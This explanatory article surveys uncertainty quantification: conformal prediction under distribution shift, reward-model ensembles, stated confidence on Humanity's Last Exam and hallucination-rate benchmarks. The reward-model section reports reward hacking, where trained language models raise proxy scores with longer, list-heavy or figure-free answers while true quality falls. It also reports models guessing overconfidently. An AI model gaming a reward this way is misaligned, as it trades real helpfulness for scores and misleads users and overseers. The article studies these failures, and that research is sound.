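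For example, suppose the uncertainties of atoms in a perfect crystal follow a bell curve with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and atoms beside a gap have an uncertainty of 1.7. The highest value among 100 ordinary atoms is about 1.5 on average, so a threshold of 1.6 separates a perfect crystal from one with a gap. Among 10,000 ordinary atoms the highest value is about 1.8, so the perfect crystal exceeds the threshold too. Averaging over all the atoms doesn't solve the problem, because ten atoms around a gap raise the average by 0.07 in a crystal of 100 atoms but by only 0.0007 in one of 10,000.

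Researchers disagree on where to set such thresholds. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports force thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4 eV per ångström in some studies and 1 to 2 in others. It proposes deriving them from the distribution of training errors. This rule is consistent, but a threshold based on typical errors may still be too low for the largest of thousands of values.

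The high uncertainty in large perfect crystals did reflect real errors, however. Lortaraprasert and colleagues found that the most uncertain atoms there had unusual surroundings and larger force errors than the most uncertain atoms in small crystals. Yet retraining on these crystals barely reduced the ensemble's uncertainty. Adding perfect crystals of 500 atoms lowered the highest force variance by about 0.0001 (eV/Å)², while adding small crystals with a missing atom lowered it by about 0.01 (eV/Å)² in crystals of that kind. These figures measure the spread of the ensemble's predictions, so they don't directly show how much the predicted forces improved.

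The researchers suggest that the training loss is responsible because it averages over all atoms, so a few badly predicted ones among 500 barely affect the weights. In active learning, even an uncertainty estimate that finds the worst predictions can therefore select examples from which the model learns little.

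## Conformal prediction: a coverage guarantee when the population changes

The recalibration methods in the previous section correct a model's own error bars. Conformal prediction can work without them, setting the width of an interval directly from the errors the model made on held-back examples. A proof guarantees how often the intervals will contain the true value. The proof holds for any model, even a bad one, but it assumes that new cases come from the same population as the held-back examples.

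### From calibration errors to an interval

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of n other examples, called the calibration set, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user accepts.
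4. Give every new prediction an interval that extends this far above and below it.

For 90% intervals, α is 0.1. With 99 calibration examples, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3 °C, a prediction of 20 °C gets an interval of 17 to 23 °C. With fewer than nine examples, the position lies past the end of the list, and the interval must be infinitely wide.

The guarantee is

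P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new input, C(X) is its interval and Y is the true outcome. It requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. In symbols, let Zᵢ be the input and outcome of example i, and let Zₙ₊₁ be the new case. Then

(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1))

for every reordering σ. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition.

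If the 99 calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the error on the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true outcome. This argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the model is, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

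A careless split of the data can break exchangeability even when the population stays the same. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines from many sensor readings per engine. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals with a 95% target covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they instead set aside random readings, the model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the calibration data were too small and coverage fell to 90%.

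### Coverage is an average over cases

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and the intervals cover 98% of them, while the other 20% are hard and the intervals cover only 58%. Average coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but someone who sees only hard cases will find the true value outside the interval about four times in ten. If the population changes so that half the cases are hard, coverage drops to 78%, even though the model and its intervals perform as before on each kind of case.

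For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of an interval. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that these sets met their coverage guarantee on ordinary test images, but not after the researchers resampled the same images to change how common each class was.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, for continuous inputs, any method that achieved 90% coverage at every single input, rather than only on average across inputs, would need intervals of infinite average length if it had to work for every possible population.

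### When the errors change

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the original population. With plenty of calibration data, a 90% interval has a half-width of 1.645. The table shows what happens if the errors change but the intervals stay the same.

| Errors in the new population | Coverage of ±1.645 | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (no change) | 90% | 1.645 |
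| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 59% | 3.29 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 9% | 4.28 |

When the standard deviation doubles, 1.645 is only 0.82 standard deviations, and 59% of a bell curve lies that close to its centre. When the predictions are biased by 3, the interval contains the truth only if the random part of the error offsets enough of the bias by falling between −4.645 and −1.355, which happens about 9% of the time.

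Coverage fell similarly in a test on steel. In *SteelAgent*, Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues (2026) analysed predictions of tensile strength from composition and heat treatment. They used conformalised quantile regression with a target coverage of 90%. In this method, the model predicts a lower and an upper limit for each steel, and the calibration step moves both limits by the same amount.

| Steels left out of training and calibration | Coverage | Average width, MPa |
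|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 37.6% | 412 |

For steels from a new source, the intervals were only 9% wider than for random records, yet they missed the true strength more than half the time. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar failure in five models of chronic kidney disease, also with a 90% target. Coverage was 80–98% on test patients from the original dataset but below 25% on patients from another database.

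A shift in the inputs doesn't have to reduce coverage, however. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are always off by exactly 1. Intervals of ±1 will cover the truth for any population of inputs. Coverage depends on whether the errors change, which can be hard to foresee. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) calibrated classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. The period was the same for every task, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests detected a distribution shift in all eight tasks, but the measured size of the shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage.

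### Reweighting the calibration errors

If only the mix of inputs has changed, one can correct for it. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs have a new distribution, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Each calibration error then gets the weight

w(x) = density of input x in the new population / density of x in the old one

and the method takes a weighted quantile. In the example with easy and hard cases, 100 calibration examples would include about 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones. If half of the new cases are hard, each hard example gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each easy one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The hard examples now carry half the total weight, as they should.

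Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they resampled the test data so that low sound frequencies and high values of one thickness measurement became more common. They repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%.

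| | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary intervals, shifted inputs | 82.2% |
| Reweighted with the true weights | 90.8% |
| Reweighted with estimated weights | 91.0% |

The researchers knew the true weights only because they had created the shift themselves. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This method requires many inputs from the new population, but none of their outcomes.

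Reweighting also has a cost. Coverage varied more from one repetition to the next, because the result depends mostly on the examples with large weights. A common formula for the effective number of calibration examples is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which gives 64 for the 100 examples above.

The assumption that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed is harder to check, because new inputs can't confirm it without their outcomes. If a sensor ages and starts to read differently for the same gas concentration, the inputs may still look ordinary. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, warn that it is often impossible to detect when the assumptions of conformal prediction fail.

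### Inputs outside the training range

Reweighting calibration errors works only if some of them come from inputs like the new ones. If the old population contains only days below 25 °C and the new days are all above 30 °C, the old population's density is zero at every new input, so computing the weight there would require dividing by zero. All the calibration errors come from cool days, and they can't be reweighted to estimate the errors on hot days.

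The method can at least signal this. It adds an infinite error to the list, weighted by the new input's weight, to stand for the new input's unknown error. If that weight is more than a share α of the total, the weighted quantile is infinite and so is the interval. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 10 and the new input has a weight of 2. Its share is 2/12, or 17%, which is more than the α of 10% for a 90% interval, so the interval is infinite.

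Lawal and colleagues tested this on seven engineering datasets, with a coverage target of 95%. In five, the test inputs lay entirely beyond the training range, such as concrete older than 28 days or a power plant on days hotter than any in its training record. In the other two, the engines and a set of air-quality sensors, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome changed.

On held-out test data from the same distribution as the training data, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under the severe shifts, average coverage over the seven datasets was 48% for split conformal prediction and 56% for conformalised quantile regression. It was 75% for a version that scales its intervals by a Gaussian process's standard deviation, but its coverage ranged from 100% for concrete to 32% for the water resistance of yachts.

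Calibration can be useless when the population changes, as happened in a test on the heating needs of simulated buildings. Models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and had to predict the heating needs of buildings with 40%. Conformalised quantile regression used decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the last value at which they split the data. In one run, its average prediction stayed at 22.8 kWh per square metre, while the correct average was 25.4. Its intervals contained the correct value for only 4% of the buildings, because calibration had widened them by an amount suited to errors at lower glazing.

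The reweighted version returned an infinite interval for 98% of the inputs on the five datasets that required extrapolation. Unlike the narrow error bars in the radiation experiment, an infinite interval warns the user, though it doesn't show how large the error might be. The warning isn't fully reliable. For concrete, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of the inputs, and only 67% of those contained the true strength. The method can also return infinite intervals too often. Under a milder shift where the old and new inputs overlapped, it did so for 76% of the yacht cases, because the effective number of calibration examples was only about seven. Using the true weights instead of estimated ones didn't fix this.

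### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

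coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(R, Rⁱ)

where R is the list of all n + 1 errors, Rⁱ is the same list after the new case and calibration example i have swapped places, and d is the distance between the distributions of the two lists. The sum runs over the n calibration examples. Under exchangeability, a swap makes no difference, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee returns.

If the cases are independent and the new error's distribution is at distance D from that of every calibration error, each term in the sum is at most 2D − D². In the bell-curve example, doubling the standard deviation gives D = 0.32, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 54 percentage points, from 90% to 36%. The actual coverage is 59%. For the bias of 3, D is 0.81 and the bound allows a loss of 97 points, which exceeds the original 90%, so it guarantees no coverage at all.

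The bound is most informative for small shifts, where it helps explain why conformal prediction often works reasonably well on data that aren't quite exchangeable. Calculating it also requires the distribution of errors in the new population, which a user doesn't have without outcomes from that population. Barber and colleagues state that if the new population doesn't resemble the old one at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

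They also prove a version of the guarantee for weights fixed in advance, which is useful when data arrive over time. Suppose each observation counts 1% less than the one after it, and the population changed abruptly k observations ago. Coverage then falls by at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 after 300. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, such weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the unweighted method covered 89.9%.

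### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Where true outcomes keep arriving, one can also widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval at time t missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ gives a wider interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance at nine successes per miss, which is 90% coverage.

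This method needs no exchangeability. Whatever the data do, the share of misses after T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and the same step size, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof relies on the fact that if αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and always contains the true value, so αₜ can't fall any further.

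The guarantee applies to the long run, so the intervals can still miss many times in a row. Suppose a sudden bias makes every error larger than any in the calibration set, and the calibration set isn't updated. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the intervals miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below zero. A step size ten times larger cuts this to three misses but makes the interval widths vary more in stable periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods designed to address this trade-off.

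Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a model refitted to roughly the last five years of trading. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ordinary conformal intervals fell far short of 90% coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to it. Coverage was averaged over two-year windows, so the averages could hide a few weeks of poor coverage at the start of the crisis.

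The method suits share prices because the true outcome is known a day later, but a climate projection for 2080 offers no such feedback. For a physics surrogate, the original solver could supply the true answers, but running it after every prediction would use up the computing time the surrogate was meant to save. Even with prompt feedback, the method's output may be of limited use. In Lee's supply-chain tasks, the adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but its sets of possible answers became much less informative.

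## Language models: reward-model ensembles and stated confidence

Adjusting an interval after every miss requires a steady supply of true outcomes. Developers training a language model to give better answers don't have one, because people can't judge every answer the model writes. They therefore train a second network, a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

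This training produces its own distribution shift, because it makes any kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly more common. A radiation surrogate's errors, by contrast, don't change the clouds. Researchers have used ensembles of reward models in the hope that the members would disagree about answers that are scored too highly.

### From human choices to a score

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁:

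1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

A 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance and a 3-point lead to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The second method usually maximises

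average score − λ × KL divergence

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts against it.

Both methods favour extreme scores, but the reward model learned from ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has some odd feature that earns it a far higher score than it deserves. A test on 1,000 held-back answers has less than a 10% chance of including one, so the reward model can easily pass. But if the language model writes 12,500 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, there is a 71% chance that at least one has the odd feature and wins, so this rare error decides most of the outputs.

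In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe how the reward model's score and the true quality of the answers typically rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while the quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

### Penalising disagreement

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the measure of true quality, so that people didn't have to read every answer. They trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large one. The training data covered 46,000 prompts. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

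Each ensemble had five reward models, all built on the same pretrained language model and trained on the same data. They differed in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The following made-up scores illustrate the differences, with a multiple of 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

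| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that fools one member | −1 | 11, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Bad answer that fools every member | −1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean picks the bad one and the two conservative rules pick the good one. All three rules pick the last answer if the language model ever produces it.

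In experiments with best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three ensemble rules raised the judge's final score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500, while the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which kept the language model so close to its starting point that quality fell considerably.

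The ensemble's variance also gave some warning. While a language model trained against the mean score with clean labels, the variance between members almost tripled as the answers became less familiar. When the score included a penalty for variance, the variance grew much less, because the penalty discouraged answers on which the members disagreed.

### The same pretraining, the same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, reached a more cautious conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on one pretrained network would be too alike. To test this, they pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each network five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries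 that stay true to the article.

This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, which could be combined into two kinds of five-member ensemble. Each member of a "pretrain" ensemble came from a different pretraining run, while all members of a "finetune" ensemble, like those of Coste and colleagues, shared one.

The scores needed adjusting before they could be combined, because training on preferences determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt and leaves open any constant added to all of them. One reward model might score two answers 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0. The preference is the same, but the variance of the two models' scores for each answer is 4, and taking the lowest score would always use the second model's. For the two tasks with preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the sum of each pair's scores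 towards zero.

The reward models were nearly equal in accuracy on held-back data. Within each task and size, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. Their differences became apparent under optimisation. When the researchers used two reward models with different pretrainings to pick the best of 16 answers, the two picks differed more than half the time, on both the Reddit summary task and the assistant task. The reward models' rankings of new answers also became less similar as reinforcement learning proceeded on the Reddit task.

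Reward models with the same pretraining agreed with each other more, but they were often wrong together. They gave high scores to answers that one of them had picked, while reward models with different pretraining scored the same answers significantly lower. In the earlier algebra for ensembles, shared pretraining raises the correlation between the members' errors, so the spread of their scores understates those errors.

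A larger reward model evaluated the answers. For Reddit summaries, it rated the best-of-n answer above the original language model's answer in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model selected the answer, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble, and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. These figures are for the largest reward models used for selection, with each ensemble's scores averaged. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with pretrain ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size.

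The judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons with a language model that had not seen those data. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's had. The same concern applies to the experiments of Coste and colleagues, whose small reward models learned directly from the preferences of the model that judged them. Where that model was wrong about what people want, an answer that exploited the mistake would have counted as an improvement.

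### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the language models had learned to write. Even with a pretrain ensemble, reinforcement learning produced habits that the reward models favoured for no good reason:

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | About half of all answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data |
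| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became much shorter and left out numbers |

The preference data partly explain the longer summaries, because people had preferred slightly longer ones with slightly more copying. Training then pushed length and copying far beyond anything in the data. The news summaries may have a simpler explanation, since a short summary without figures contains little that could be false. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, yet training against three of the five ensemble members separately also raised their share to about half.

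An ensemble can make such habits more prominent than a random sample of its errors would suggest. If only one of five members overrates an answer, the other four hold down its combined score and a penalty for variance lowers it further, so training does little to encourage similar answers. When all five overrate an answer, its score isn't lowered, and training keeps moving the language model towards it. This requires no information about which errors are shared. Training only optimises the combined score, and shared errors are the main ones that still raise it once the ensemble has suppressed the individual ones.

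Reward models are a harder test for ensembles than the corrupted photographs were, because training against an ensemble's scores favours the mistakes its members share, which blurring an image doesn't do. Eisenstein and colleagues add that training can move the answers far from the preference data, where ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are often too certain, as they were in the classifier tests.

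*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three final scoring layers instead of three separate reward models, and performed about as well as a full ensemble. This saves a lot of computation, but the scoring layers, like the heads of the physics surrogate DiverseNO, depend on the same internal features, so they will probably share any mistake that comes from those features.

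*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves both halves of the earlier result. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, then as the ensemble grows, the language model trained against it approaches the one that the true reward would have produced. If the members share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it, as in the earlier algebra, and training converges to the behaviour that the biased average rewards.

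### Predicting one's own success on new tasks

A language model can also assess its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested two methods. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the second, the researchers trained the model to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that it would get the question right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know".

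The first method gave encouraging results across varied tasks, and improved when the model was shown several of its own attempts before judging one. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source text or a hint for a maths problem. On tasks absent from its training, P(IK) still partly separated the questions the model would answer correctly from those it would not, but it was poorly calibrated.

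As with the discard test, a model can rank its answers well without being well calibrated. Suppose a model learns P(IK) from trivia questions and is then given chemistry problems. It assigns 80% to easy problems and 60% to hard ones, but solves only 40% and 10% of them. The ranking is still correct, so a user with time to check half the answers should start with the hard problems. But a user who accepted the answers rated 60% would be accepting wrong answers nine times in ten. The relation between P(IK) and accuracy that the model learned on trivia does not hold for chemistry, just as the recalibrated error bars for materials did not hold for unfamiliar examples.

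### Humanity's Last Exam

Current language models are far more capable than those of 2022, and the best-known figures on their stated confidence come from a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced this set of expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Testers ask each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%.

They then compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which is like the expected calibration error except that it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group before averaging, then takes the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count for more. In the first section's example, the expected calibration error was 6 points, and the root-mean-square version is 7.7.

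When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration error above 80%, according to the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety. Newer models do much better on both measures, as these leaderboard entries show.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked model | 54.8 | 39 |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5 | 20 |
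| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 |

Much of this improvement could have come from higher accuracy, without any change in the confidence models state. A model that states 94% confidence every time has a calibration error of 89 points if it gets 5% of the questions right, and 39 points if it gets 55% right. Comparing models of equal accuracy avoids this problem. The second-ranked model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51, so their stated confidence did differ. The second-ranked model's average confidence was at most about 67%, because the calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

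The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and the final test has 2,500 questions. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident about each of 10,000 questions will get about 1,000 wrong. On a test made up of only those 1,000, it would score 0% with 90% confidence. The filter should affect newer models less, because the organisers didn't use them to choose the questions, but different models do share mistakes.

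The answer key also contained errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and corrected the questions, then scored models again. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on the whole test rose from 40% to 48% and calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Many of the confident answers that the old key marked wrong were correct. The 49-point error on the corrected test is still very large.

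Outsiders rarely know what text a leading model was trained on, so it is also unclear how far the exam measures out-of-sample confidence in the strict sense. Its questions are unlike most of what users ask, so a calibration error on the exam is a warning about very hard questions and may be a poor guide to a model's confidence on routine ones.

### Answering or admitting ignorance

Stated confidence matters less if a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* doesn't reward declining, since its main score is the share of correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the exam's calibration error doesn't measure false answers either. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and the worst possible when they are all right.

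Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that does take declining into account. It began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the firm behind it, Artificial Analysis, removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

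This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. It varies widely among leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

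The rate leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly, so it can be high for a model that makes few errors overall. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other published figures, it gives these approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
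|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 despite its higher rate, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gives by far the fewest wrong answers, but also the fewest right ones.

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model answers, not how good its uncertainty estimates are. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same perfectly calibrated confidence, with 90% confidence in their answers to 50 questions and 20% in their answers to another 50. The first model answers everything and gets 55 right and 45 wrong, so its rate is 45 out of 45, or 100%. The second answers only when it is more than half sure. It gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, so its rate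 is 5 out of 55, or 9%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, but its refusals would not show which answers it knew.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If only right answers count, the first model scores higher, 55 to 45, and developers who train for such a score will teach their models to guess. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the second scores higher, 40 to 10.

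Developers can therefore change how often models guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The rate can also rise between versions. On the revised questions, it was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also depends on the questions used. Argon's rate was 4% on the revised set but 15% on the original set, which Artificial Analysis used in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

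## What training data cannot reveal about errors elsewhere

A language model's confidence on very hard questions and a surrogate's error bar for a very dense cloud both come from a model fitted to other cases. A short argument that applies to any method shows that those cases alone can establish little about errors on new ones.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model has to predict y from x, and all its training examples have x between 0 and 1. In world A, y = x everywhere. In world B, y = x up to x = 1, and beyond that

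y = x + 2(x − 1)²

The curves for worlds A and B have the same height and slope at x = 1, so the data contain no sign of a change. At x = 3, the true value is 3 in world A and 11 in world B.

The training examples are identical in both worlds, so a method that uses only those examples must give the same prediction and the same interval at x = 3. An interval of 3 ± 0.5 contains the true value in world A but misses it by a wide margin in world B. An interval that contains the true value in both worlds must be at least 8 wide, and any single prediction is off by at least 4 in at least one world.

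Random starting weights don't help. Suppose a method's intervals contain the truth 95% of the time in each world. The method produces the same distribution of intervals in both worlds, so at least 90% of them must contain both 3 and 11. Other worlds could have any value at x = 3, so a method that had to be right in all of them would need an infinite interval. The reweighted conformal method returned infinite intervals for most inputs beyond its calibration data.

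A million more examples between 0 and 1 would change nothing, and neither would recalibration on held-back examples from that range. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because both worlds give the data the same probability:

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(A)/P(B)

Someone who starts out 90% sure of world A and gives world B the other 10% will still be 90% sure of A after any amount of training data. Their prediction at x = 3 is 3.8 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and both numbers come from the prior. A single measurement at x = 3 would show which world is real.

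The argument shows only that the training data can't justify a narrow interval at x = 3, not that the interval is wrong. A useful out-of-sample interval requires an assumption about how the pattern continues outside the training range. Most methods make this assumption implicitly. For example, an ensemble of ReLU networks extrapolates in straight lines.

### Training a model to report its own ignorance

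Some classifiers are trained to estimate their own uncertainty by outputting a distribution over probabilities, which should be wide when there is little evidence. Evidential deep learning, one of the methods that Grefsrud and colleagues tested, works this way. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that minimising the losses in common use doesn't produce distributions that represent this uncertainty faithfully.

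Their main example is a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads. A model can learn a single estimate of θ by minimising squared error, because the expected loss is lowest at the true chance. Now let the model output a distribution Q over θ, and let the loss be the average squared error of values drawn from Q. If Q has mean m and variance v, and y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the loss for one toss is

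(y − m)² + v

The variance can only add to the loss, so the loss is lowest when Q puts all its probability on a single value of θ. After seven heads in ten tosses, that value is 0.7, and the best Q is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove the same result for any convex loss, including the negative log-likelihood.

The usual remedy is to penalize narrow distributions, with a weight λ. They prove that if λ is too small, Q is still a single point however little data there is, and if λ is too large, Q never settles on the true chance however much there is. Their theorems don't settle what happens for values of λ in between, so they also ran simulations. They divided the possible values of θ into 1,000 bins and calculated the entropy of Q. The table converts their results for a fair coin into the approximate number of bins that Q covers.

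| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 63 | 7 |
| 10 | 990 | 290 | 29 |

In the lower three rows, uncertainty falls with more data, as it should, but its size depends on a weight, λ, that the developer picks. With λ = 0.5, the widths happen to be close to those that Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior. However, a λ that suits one coin can be wrong for another. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, λ = 0.5 gives a width of about 61 bins after 1,000 tosses, while Bayes' rule gives about 29.

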